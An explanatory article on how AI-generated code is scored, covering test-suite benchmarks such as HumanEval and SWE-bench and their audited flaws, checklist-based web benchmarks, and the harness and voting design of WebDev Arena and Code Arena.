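# Scoring Open-Ended Code Generation Without Predefined Tests

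## How test suites score code, and what is lost without one

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the programs that a language model writes in response. In most well-known benchmarks, the rule is a test suite, a fixed set of executable checks that a program passes or fails. Other benchmarks use open-ended tasks, such as "build a chess game" or "make a website for my bakery", which many different programs could satisfy and which come with no test suite. A person or an automated system must then judge whether each result is good, and a published ranking of models may rest entirely on thousands of these judgments. Test suites are the obvious standard to compare such a ranking against, but they are less reliable than their reputation suggests.

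### A function and three tests

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that they wrote by hand. One of the problems is to find the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Here it is with a correct solution filled in and three tests:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
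    """Return the sorted unique common elements of two lists."""
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))

assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
assert common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
assert common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
```

The model receives the function's name and description and has to write the rest. Each line beginning with `assert` runs the function on one input and compares the result with the known answer. The program fails if any comparison fails. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 such tests per problem.

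Earlier benchmarks mostly compared the text of a generated program with the text of a reference solution. This works badly because the same function can be written in many ways. For example, a loop and a set intersection can both correctly find the elements two lists share, yet have almost no text in common. Chen and colleagues found that programs with the wrong behaviour often scored higher on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap, than programs with the right behaviour. Tests avoid this problem because they check only what the program does.

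A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a score also has to fix how many attempts count. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, the evaluators generate n programs, where n is at least k, count the c programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain nothing but failures. Take n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible selections, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. There is a tempting shortcut, which is to take the observed success rate of 0.3 and compute 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, but Chen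 and colleagues show that this is biased. It comes out too low on average, because chance errors in the success rate no longer cancel once the formula raises them to the fifth power. Their own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

### From single functions to real software

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, applied the same idea to existing projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue, came with tests and installed without errors. The model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, and the graders run tests it had no access to. At least one of these tests failed before the human developers' fix and passed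 after it. A median of 51 other tests per task check whether the rest of the project still works. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

Two later versions now get most of the attention. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of the original tasks in 2024 and kept 500 that seemed sound, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Pro is harder and has 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

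### What a test suite provides

The most useful thing about a test suite is that someone writes it before the model under test writes anything, so nobody can change the standard to favor an output that looks impressive. Outsiders can also read the tests and dispute them, as several teams have done with SWE-bench.

The same patch run against the same tests will also get the same verdict nearly every time. The exceptions arise because some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, reran suspicious tests 20 times each to filter these out, and OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail merely because of the operating system or Python version. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. SWE-bench extracts passes and failures from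 a text log, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that the extraction code garbled the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines. After they fixed it, 79 patches that had counted as successes on SWE-bench Verified turned out to be failures.

Test suites also score models on a fixed scale. A score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified means that a model resolved 300 of 500 tasks, regardless of which other models have taken the benchmark. A rating based on comparing models with one another depends on which models are included. Most of the cost of a test suite is in building it. After that, evaluating each new model takes running time and some computing, but no panel of judges.

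### Tests that accept wrong programs

The three tests above can pass an incorrect program. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) give a ChatGPT solution that finds the shared elements, sorts them, and then turns the sorted list into a set to remove repeats. A Python set does not preserve order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 happen to stay in order, so the program passes. Given [6, 8, 1] for both inputs, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

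EvalPlus uses a language model to write awkward inputs, mutates them to produce many more, and compares each program's output with the reference solution's. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. On the expanded test suite, pass@k fell by up to 19.3–28.9% across 26 models, depending on k, and two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, moved ahead of ChatGPT. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

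SWE-bench has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its graders run only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues took the passing patches of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and ran each project's complete test suite instead, and on average 7.8% of the patches failed. They then had a model write new tests to find differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the developers' patch. It found differences for 29.6% of the patches, though a difference doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. When they examined 77 of these patches by hand, 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were right, and they could not decide on the other 51, even with the written issue, a reference fix and the entire codebase. They estimated that scores were inflated by about 6 percentage points in total.

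Estimates of this error also depend on how hard the auditors look. *UTBoost*, which used GPT-4o to generate tests, found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write deliberately faulty patches that still passed every existing test, and then to write further tests to catch them. It found weak suites in 251 tasks. Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

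Some of that drop is open to argument. One task was to pass a PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The existing test used a text password. The new test also uses passwords of other types, such as whole numbers, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the password to text. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the reference fix handles numeric passwords, but a different auditor could decide that a competent developer need not foresee them and call the new test too strict. Yu and colleagues also found by inspection that their tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the reference fix, and corrected these tests before reporting the results. Even without those 53 tasks, the strengthened suites reject 1,683 patches.

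### Tests that reject correct programs

In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked mainly for the opposite error. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests accept only one particular implementation, in 18.8% they check for features that the issue never mentions, and the remaining faulty tasks have assorted problems. Those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the 500, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates for the whole benchmark.

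In an example from pylint, a code checker, the issue is that a diagram tool ignores type hints. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the developers chose for their own fix and that does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without using that name fails at the import, before any checks run.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the whole set), with a researcher making the final decision. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). By then, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

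*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026) is the most thorough search so far for tests that are too strict. It used two language models as judges. Each read an issue and its tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both judges thought that some such fix would fail. On 206 tasks whose status was already clear from human audits and past results, the pair caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, the issue is that a date widget crashes when someone submits an enormous year, but the test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", which no reader of the issue could guess.

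Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, of which 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison they did the same on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed there. A patch can pass a looser test and still be wrong, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of patches that the flagged tests had wrongly rejected.

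Together with *SWE-ABS*, these figures cast doubt on SWE-bench scores quoted to the decimal. Stronger tests lowered the leading system's score by 16.6 points, and looser ones would raise the score of one system in the top 30 by as much as 12. The two errors do not cancel out in the ranking either. All 30 systems changed places under the stronger tests, and 28 would under the looser ones.

### Remembered answers

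SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fix, which is called contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified tasks, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue for at least some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification code to do this.

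Contamination and strict tests reinforce each other. If a test depends on a name that the issue leaves out, a model that has memorized the name will outscore one that only understands the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it.

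Some leaks don't depend on the model's memory. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual count which found that, for 32.67% of successful patches, the solution was already in the issue or its comments.

Newer models still have this problem. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases from a specification, measured how much of each generated program consists of 12-token sequences that also occur in the original repository. The overlap exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks for each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and on none for eight other models. Developers can screen for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked its Opus 4.7 results on the SWE-bench family for signs of it and left the suspect problems out of its headline scores. But the score then depends on the developer's own screening, which removes part of the appeal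 of a fixed public test.

### Patches that pass and that nobody would merge

Even when the tests are fair and the model has memorised nothing, a project may still reject a patch that passes. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who or what had written each. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Adjusted for that baseline, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test-based score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the issue.

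Human contributors can normally respond to review comments, but the models had only one attempt, and the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The result is therefore little evidence of what a current model could do with feedback, though it does show how much a passing grade leaves out. The 68% also means that experts on a project would have sent back about a third of the code that the project had already accepted. Scoring code with people instead of tests introduces this kind of noise.

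METR also assumed that patches which failed the tests were wrong, because it found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of the 27 issues it checked. That result fits poorly with the audits of strict tests, but the sample is small, and the difference may be partly because METR included models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Weaker models fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to faulty tests. As models improve, those failures become rarer, and faulty tasks account for a larger share of the failures that remain. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, the top 30 systems resolve only 31% of the tasks flagged as faulty, compared with 88% of the others. Faulty tests therefore distort scores more near the top of a leaderboard, where people most want to tell models apart.

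### "Build a basic chess game"

This request comes from Arena, which runs WebDev Arena, where visitors vote on competing web applications. It is five words long and includes no codebase or reference solution.

Much of a chess web application is testable in principle, because chess has exact rules. For example, White has 20 legal first moves, a king may not castle out of check, and a pawn that reaches the far side must become another piece. After 1. f3 e5 2. g4 Qh4, Black has won. A test author could write hundreds of positions with the right answers, and add checks that suit almost any web application, such as whether the page loads and whether the browser reports errors.

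For other qualities, no one can write down a correct answer in advance. These include whether a player can tell the bishops from the pawns at a glance, whether it is obvious whose turn it is, and whether the computer opponent, if there is one, is fun to play against. A program could get every rule right and pass every test but still be miserable to use.

Even the exact part is hard to test, because a test needs a way to interact with the program. HumanEval specifies the function's name and the form of its input. SWE-bench supplies a codebase with established names, but its tests still relied on `get_annotation`, a name the task hadn't specified. The chess request specifies no interface at all. Suppose someone writes the tests against one finished game, in which `legalMoves("e2")` returns a list of squares. Another game that numbers its squares from 0 to 63 and finds the same moves with `getMoves(52)`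 is just as correct, but it fails every test. Testing through the screen has a similar problem. A script that clicks on e2 and then on e4 fails if players have to drag the pieces, and a script that goes on to move for Black fails if the computer has already replied.

A benchmark can specify the names and controls in advance, as scripted tests for web pages generally must. But then the model no longer makes those choices, and much of the purpose of an open-ended task is to measure how well it makes them.

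Benchmarks with open-ended requests use three substitutes for a test suite. People can try two applications made from the same request and vote for the better one, as they do on WebDev Arena and in Zhuo, Jin and colleagues' *BigCodeArena* (2025). A model can instead judge the code or screenshots of the application. Or a browser agent, a model that clicks, types and navigates, can operate the application to check what works.

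## What counts as good when the request is short and vague

"Build a basic chess game" is a fairly typical request. *WebDev Arena*, a 2025 analysis by LMArena (now called Arena), reports that the median request on the site is 11 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and that a quarter are 7 tokens or fewer. A typical SWE-bench issue is far longer. Longer requests have gaps too. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) classed 63.4% of 369 real requests as not fully specified. Whoever judges the result has to supply the missing criteria, which depend a good deal on the kind of application.

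### What people ask for

LMArena sorted WebDev Arena's requests into 11 categories by topic. The largest were website design (15.3%), game development (12.1%) and clone development (11.6%), where users ask for a copy of an existing product such as WhatsApp. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also lists simulations, AI applications, digital tools and "multilingual queries" among the topics in a public sample of the site's data. A Spanish request for a game could go under either games or multilingual queries, so the shares are rough. Zhuo and colleagues tried to cluster about 14,000 BigCodeArena conversations in the same way and found no clear boundaries between topics.

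For Code Arena, the successor to WebDev Arena, Arena created seven new categories from more than 250,000 requests and let a request belong to several. About 29% of requests are for something modeled on a known product or interface, and 15.3% are for simulations. The share of requests for company websites, dashboards and consumer applications is growing, while the share for games and simulations is shrinking.

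Model rankings change from one category to the next. In LMArena's analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash varied the most, ranking among the lowest models for games but doing much better elsewhere. Performance also varied within categories. DeepSeek-R1 did significantly better with job boards than with portfolio websites, though both count as website design. Such narrow topics have fewer votes, so some of this variation is probably chance. But newer models are also stronger in some categories than others. On Code Arena's category leaderboards, GPT-5.5 was especially strong in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark in brand websites and consumer applications.

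An overall ranking therefore averages over whatever mix of requests visitors submit. Someone who wants a website for a bakery has little use for votes on chess games. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about LMArena's data, which covers prompts of all kinds, about 30% of them about programming, and argues for leaderboards that users can define themselves.

### The same five requests

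Some of these requests came from sample prompts on WebDev Arena's main screen. Five of those samples were the most common requests in the data: a clone of the code editors VS Code or Cursor (4,189 times), a clone of WhatsApp (3,385), a game of chess (3,154), a clone of Hacker News (2,740) and a Twitter profile page (2,544). If each of these requests led to one vote, the five account for about 15% of the 103,096 votes.

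LMArena removed duplicates, which left 61,473 votes, and recalculated each model's arena score, the rating that it estimates from the votes. The order hardly changed. Among 25 model versions, the top three and the bottom five kept their places. An early version of Grok 3 moved the most, falling from fourth to seventh, but only 11 points had separated those places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, though its lead over second place shrank from 117 points to 102. LMArena attributes the changes in scores mainly to the smaller amount of data. Claude may also have done particularly well on the sample prompts.

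So the sample prompts did not create the ranking. But they make the evidence narrower than the number of votes suggests, because 3,154 requests for the same chess game reveal much less about a model than 3,154 different ones would.

### Stated, implied and a matter of taste

A request states some criteria, implies others and leaves the rest to taste. One Code Arena user asked for a chess game with highlighted legal moves, captures, detection of check and checkmate, a move history and an optional computer opponent. A judge can check that list item by item. "Build a basic chess game" states almost nothing, but it still implies captures, checkmate and the rejection of illegal moves, because a program without them isn't chess. Even the longer request omits castling and pawn promotion, which any chess player would still expect.

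It is often unclear what a request implies. For example, someone who wants to play chess alone needs a computer opponent, while someone else may take a "basic" chess game to mean two people sharing a screen. The user who wrote the longer request settled this by mentioning it, but with the shorter request each judge has to decide. Requests for clones are even less clear. VS Code has an enormous number of features, and since nobody expects a clone to include all of them, the judge has to decide which ones a fair clone needs.

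Implied criteria are hard to list in advance but easy to notice when an application breaks one. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) took 67 conversations in which people developed games with an AI agent and turned the users' complaints into requirements. For example, a complaint that the player falls through platforms became a requirement that the player can stand on them. A model drafted the requirements, and human annotators checked them against the games, which gave 323 labels for broken requirements and 89 for working ones. The method can find only requirements that some game has broken and some user has complained about.

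Test authors have the same trouble, as the SWE-bench test for the date widget showed. But an open-ended task has no single list of tests for auditors to correct, and each judge may set a different standard for what counts as good.

Two sensible people can disagree on matters of taste, such as the colors of the board or whether the pieces should glide or jump, without either being wrong. If voters split evenly over two color schemes, more careful voting won't produce a right answer.

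### Short lists of criteria

Arena names three criteria for Code Arena, where people compare two running applications:

- **Functionality:** whether the application does what it is supposed to do.
- **Usability:** whether it is clear, responsive and intuitive.
- **Fidelity:** whether it matches the design or behavior that the user requested.

Its description of the voting step adds design, taste and aesthetics. These criteria overlap. A game that allows illegal castling fails on functionality and arguably on fidelity too, since the user asked for chess. Fidelity is also hard to judge when the request is 11 tokens long and describes no design. But voters don't have to decide which criterion a fault belongs to, because a pairwise vote is one overall choice.

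Li and colleagues divide their criteria differently, into the intention behind the request, static quality and dynamic behavior. When they have a model score applications, they also include code quality, which someone who only plays the game cannot see.

### WebCoderBench's 24 metrics

In *WebCoderBench*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to compile a much fuller list and quantify every item. They sampled 5,000 requests from one week of use of an industrial partner's AI service and merged multi-message conversations into single requests. They then removed duplicates and requests that reviewers could not understand, that lacked necessary files or that did not suit a plain web page. This left 1,572 requests, of which they classed 764 as clear, 730 as intermediate and 78 as vague. A clear request might list every field of a contact form, an intermediate one might ask for a to-do list application,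 and one example of a vague request is "Create a tool to improve my work efficiency."

Next, three language models drafted checklists of the functions, visual features and content that each request called for. Human experts merged and corrected the drafts, keeping items that at least two of the models had marked as essential. For a request for a minimalist Pomodoro timer that plays a sound when it finishes, the functional checklist has five items: set the duration, start, pause, reset and play the sound. The user mentioned only the sound. The other four are reasonable inferences, but the list omits breaks between work periods, which many users of the Pomodoro technique would consider just as essential.

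The checklists supply three of the 24 metrics. The other 21 measure general quality, which does not depend on the request. Five metrics use model judges, and 19 follow fixed rules. Liu and colleagues group them into nine "perspectives":

| Perspective | Metrics | Weight | What one of the metrics measures |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Functional alignment | 1 | 13.8% | Share of the functional checklist met |
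| Content alignment | 1 | 12.5% | Share of the content checklist met |
| Content quality | 4 | 12.1% | Whether images and other resources load |
| Code quality | 5 | 12.0% | Errors in the browser's log |
| Performance | 1 | 11.5% | Loading speed and responsiveness |
| Accessibility | 3 | 9.9% | Whether the page fits a phone screen |
| Visual alignment | 1 | 9.7% | Share of the visual checklist met |
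| Maintainability | 2 | 9.6% | Amount of unused code |
| Visual quality | 6 | 9.0% | Size of the largest blank area |

The three alignment perspectives make up 36% of the weight. The other 64% goes to qualities that the benchmark measures the same way whatever the user asked for.

These general rules sometimes conflict with the request. The score for blank space is 10 times the square root of the percentage of the page outside the largest blank rectangle. When that rectangle fills three-quarters of the page, the score is 10 × √25 = 50 out of 100, even if the user asked for a minimalist timer. The color harmony metric also uses a formula to judge taste, with relations between hues counting for 30% and brightness for 25%.

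Some metrics are also based on very little data. An application gets no icon consistency score if it has no icons to compare, and only 4 of GPT-4o's 1,572 applications received a score, compared with 195 of GPT-5's. Liu and colleagues average only the applications that have a score, so GPT-4o's result on this metric is based on those four.

### Where the weights come from

Liu and colleagues derived the weights, which are supposed to reflect human preference, from a survey rather than from people's choices between applications. In the survey, run with their industrial partner, people ranked the nine perspectives by importance, and then the metrics within each perspective. Of 899 responses, the researchers kept the 141 that had taken more than two minutes. The respondents included 39 operations staff, 23 developers and 22 legal staff, but only 2 designers.

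They converted the rankings into weights with the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. A perspective's weight is its share of all the points. The published weights fit a scale that runs from 8 points for first place down to 0 for ninth, or 36 points per person. Even a perspective that all 141 people ranked first would get only 8/36, or 22%. A ranking records the order of a person's priorities but not the distance between them. Someone who considers a broken application worthless and someone who slightly prefers a working one can submit identical rankings. This helps explain why the weights, which range from 9.0% to 13.8%, are all close to the 11.1% that each perspective would get from an equal split.

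With these weights, Liu and colleagues scored 12 models and two agents. They first converted each metric to standard deviations above or below its average, so that metrics with different scales would be comparable. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, came first. It led in four of the nine perspectives but was below average in content quality and accessibility. Five different systems led in the other five perspectives. GLM-4.5 came second and was the only system above average in all nine, though not on every individual metric. Most of the models are from 2025, so the ranking is out of date. The more lasting finding is that no model led on every metric, so the choice of weights can decide which one comes first.

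The models also scored higher on vague requests than on clear ones. After inspecting the results by hand, Liu and colleagues concluded that vague requests give the models more freedom and fewer details to get wrong. A high score on a vague request may therefore mostly reflect an easy checklist.

### Two chess games

Suppose two models each build a basic chess game, and everyone agrees on how good the games are. Game A gets every rule right but looks drab. Game B has a beautiful board and smooth controls, but it lets a king castle out of check. The scores below are invented and out of 10. The last two columns give each game's weighted total. Function, usability and appearance count for 60%, 20% and 20% in the first of these columns, and 30%, 20% and 50% in the second.

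| | Function | Usability | Appearance | Total at 60/20/20 | Total at 30/20/50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Game A | 9 | 6 | 4 | **7.4** | 5.9 |
| Game B | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6.2 | **7.4** |

The better game is A under one set of weights and B under the other. To find the point where they tie, keep usability at 20% and call the weight on function f, which leaves 0.8 − f for appearance. Game A is 4 points ahead on function, 1 behind on usability and 5 behind on appearance, so its overall lead is

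4f − 0.2 − 5(0.8 − f) = 9f − 4.2

This is zero when f is about 0.47. Anyone who gives function more weight than that should prefer Game A, and anyone who gives it less should prefer Game B.

The choice of weights can also change real rankings. In *WebCraftBench*, Liu and colleagues give equal weight to aesthetics, usability and how well an application meets the request. Claude Opus 5 ranks first, at 1.33 standard deviations above the average model, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second, at 1.08. If aesthetics had half the weight and the other two a quarter each, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by 1.37 to 1.35.

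A scoring method can also weight criteria unintentionally. On *WebCraftBench*'s 100-point scales, the models' average scores span 26.8 points for aesthetics but only 10.4 for the functional checklist. A plain average of the raw scores would make aesthetics contribute most to the differences between models, even though it appears to weight the criteria equally. Liu and colleagues standardize the scores first for this reason.

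### Who sets the weights

In a pairwise vote, each voter sets the weights, usually without thinking of them that way, and the site records only the choice. Suppose 100 people compare the two chess games, all agree with the scores in the table and give usability a weight of 20%. If 55 of them give function more than 47%, Game A wins 55 to 45. With a different 100 people, Game B might win, although neither game has changed and nobody has made a mistake. The *WebCoderBench* survey gives some idea of how much groups can differ. Quality assurance staff gave visual quality a weight of 7.4%, while designers gave it 20.8%, but the survey included only two designers, too few to generalize from.

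*WebCraftBench* describes a real vote in which a person preferred a polished Sudoku application, which crashed when play began, to a plainer one that worked. The vote was probably not careless, because six annotators had reviewed every vote in the sample and corrected the irresponsible ones. The voter may have cared mostly about appearance, but we can't tell from the vote.

Leaving the weights to voters has the advantage that they can adjust them to the request. Most people would care more about looks in a bakery's website than in a calculator, but *WebCoderBench* applies the same weights to both. Chi and colleagues instead avoid a single score by keeping preferences and functional requirements in separate datasets, on the grounds that an application can meet every requirement and be unpleasant to use, or look better and be broken. Separate results are more informative, but anyone choosing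 one model still has to weigh the two.

A test suite sets the weight of each criterion in advance, mainly by leaving most criteria out. If the tests were a few hundred chess positions, Game A would pass, Game B would fail, and usability and appearance wouldn't count. That may be a poor way to choose a chess game, but the criteria are public, whereas nobody else knows how a voter weighed them.

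## Running the generated applications and collecting votes

Before anyone can compare two chess games, the harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a model) has to turn each model's answer into a program that runs. Voters see only the result, so they blame the model if the harness breaks a game.

### From prompt to vote on WebDev Arena

WebDev Arena opened in December 2024. A visitor typed a request, two anonymous models each built an application, and the visitor tried both. The visitor then voted that the first was better, the second was better, they tied, or both were bad. Arena has published details of most of the steps between the request and the vote.

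The site first added a system prompt, a standing instruction sent to the model with the visitor's request. The prompt described the model as an expert engineer and designer and promised a $1 million tip for a good job. The model had to write a component for React, a library for building interfaces, in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks data types. It had to style the component with Tailwind, a collection of ready-made styles, and put all the code in one file. The site then ran the file inside Next.js, a framework for React websites and the only one the site supported.

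Some instructions in the prompt decided design choices that the visitor had left open. Models had to avoid custom sizes, such as a height of exactly 600 pixels, keep a consistent color palette, and use a gray box with a dashed border wherever a placeholder image was needed. A model that followed these instructions might therefore fill a bakery's website with gray boxes. Voters compared the result with their own request, not with the prompt's instructions, so a model that ignored those instructions may even have gained votes.

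The model had to return its answer as JSON, a text format made up of named fields. One field held the code, and others held a plan, a title, a list of extra packages and the command to install them. The site installed the packages and started the application in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running unchecked code. Each sandbox was a small virtual machine with its own memory, processor time and network access that started in about 150 milliseconds.

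Some models could not reliably produce this format, so they answered in their usual way and a small OpenAI model sorted each answer into the fields. If the OpenAI model garbled a line of code, the model that wrote the code could lose the vote because of that error.

Applications with errors went to the voters like any others, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*. This is reasonable, since someone who asks for a chess game and gets an error message has received a poor result. But the voter can't tell whether the model, the converter or the sandbox caused the error.

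In WebDev Arena, each pair of applications got one vote, from the person who wrote the request. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the video arenas of August 2025 as the first in which several people could vote on the same pair. Different people's votes on the same pair therefore could not be compared in WebDev Arena.

### Ties and broken applications

About 26% of votes on WebDev Arena were ties, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chat answers. Arena, the organization behind both sites, concludes that web applications are easier to tell apart. However, the 26% appears to include votes for "both bad", which made up 18% of all votes. That would leave about 8% for ordinary ties.

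Many of the bad applications did not run properly. Models imported packages that did not exist or that they had not installed. They also wrote TypeScript that would not compile and mishandled state, the data that an application keeps while it runs, such as the positions of the pieces in a chess game. Arena names Llama 3.1 as the main source of buggy code and missing packages. The figures date from early 2025, and current models probably fail in these ways less often.

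The same mistakes must also have produced many pairs in which only one application worked. If each application had an independent 30% chance of failing, both would fail in 9% of pairs and exactly one would fail in 42%. Voters can easily choose a working game over an error message, but that choice reveals little about how good the working game is. Crashes may therefore partly explain the low tie rate, which is weak evidence that voters can judge finer differences.

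A "both bad" vote can also lose information that a test suite would keep by recording two failures. Zhuo and colleagues' BigCodeArena, which has the same four options, counts "both bad" as a tie when calculating ratings, so two crashes have the same effect as two equally excellent games.

### The cost of a required format

Arena also tested whether the JSON format affected the results by entering several models twice, with and without it, and comparing their arena scores. Every model scored higher without the format, by about 13 to 89 points, and all the gains were statistically significant. Gemini gained the most. The low end of that range is uncertain because Arena also gives the smallest gain as 16 points, for o3-mini-high.

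On the usual Elo-style scale, an 89-point lead means winning about 63% of votes, and a 13-point lead means winning 52%. Gemini without JSON would therefore beat Gemini with JSON about as often as a clearly better model would.

Arena does not establish why the format hurts. One possible reason is that the model has to write a whole application inside a JSON field, where it must escape every quotation mark and line break. The instructions also conflicted, since the system prompt asked for only React code while the format required a plan, a title and several other fields.

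Whatever the cause, the arena score measures the model and the harness together. A different output format could easily have changed the ranking, because the gains differed by as much as 76 points between models, while only 11 points separated fourth place from seventh. The ranking would have stayed the same if the format had lowered every model's score by the same amount, because only differences between scores matter.

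Using a single harness gives all models equal conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. The resulting ranking fairly compares how well the models do in that harness, which may not be the one a reader of the leaderboard intends to use.

### What Code Arena rebuilt

On November 12, 2025, Arena switched its web development leaderboard to Code Arena. Arena gave models tools to create, read and edit files and to run commands, so they no longer had to deliver an application in one answer. A model can write part of the chess game, look at its own code and correct it before the vote, for example by adding a missing import that would have broken the game on WebDev Arena. Visitors can also ask for changes over several turns, in which case they judge how well the model responds to feedback as well as its first attempt.

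Code Arena logs every file a model creates or edits and every command it runs, and saves snapshots of the project. With each vote, it stores the model version, the environment and the response time. Users can reopen a session later or share an application through a link. The software news site InfoQ (2025) emphasized that every build is open to inspection.

Someone who doubts a vote in Arena can open the same two chess games and play them. Arena calls each evaluation reproducible, but only the saved record can be reproduced. Running the models again would normally produce two different games, and another visitor might vote differently.

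The new site displays each application while the model is still building it. This makes the process easier to follow but also lets voters see which model is faster. Arena says it measures how changes to the interface affect voting and compensates for those effects before it updates the leaderboard.

Arena did not merge the old votes into the new leaderboard, because they came from a different environment and scoring system and rested on different assumptions. The JSON experiment supports this decision. Changing the output format alone had moved models by very different amounts, and Code Arena changed much more than the format, so no single correction could have put old and new scores on the same scale. The new leaderboard had to start without any votes, and the difference between a model's WebDev Arena score and a newer model's Code Arena score does not measure progress.

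### What an entry on the leaderboard stands for

In February 2026, Arena split the Code Arena leaderboard into an HTML category for applications in a single document and a React category for projects with several files. The React category requires a model to keep its files consistent with one another, which WebDev Arena could not test because it allowed only one file.

In March, Arena added three entries labeled "codex-harness": GPT-5.4 at two reasoning settings, and GPT-5.3 Codex. Codex is OpenAI's own coding agent. GPT-5.5 followed with the same label in May, and GPT-5.6 Sol on July 10. Three weeks later, Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol again, at the same reasoning setting but without the label. Readers can therefore directly compare one model in two harnesses. But a reader who looks only at the higher of the two scores, without checking the label, may be comparing OpenAI's model in OpenAI's harness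 with a rival's model in Arena's.

It also matters when votes were cast. Claude Fable 5 joined the leaderboard on June 10, 2026. On July 12, Arena recalculated its score using only votes cast on or after July 1, which excluded the first three weeks of votes. Arena gave no reason in the changelog. It has a more general rule for models it tests anonymously before their release. Since September 2025, it has marked their scores as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

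The largest extension is full-stack development, meaning applications with a server and a database behind the visible page. Arena (2026) was testing this in April, launched it on July 2 and added a separate leaderboard on July 28. Models can build applications with user accounts, stored data and connections to outside services, such as payment systems. They can run any command, search the web and put the finished application online.

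These applications are harder to judge by trying them. To check whether a chess site saves unfinished games, a voter has to create an account, start a game, leave and come back. Even then, the voter can miss some faults. Full-stack Code Arena supports row-level security, which is rules about which users may read which rows of a database. If a model gets these rules wrong, one player might be able to read another's private messages, but a voter with a single account would probably never notice. A test suite could check for this by creating two accounts and using one to request the other's data. Web search further complicates judging because two models given the same request on different days may find different information.

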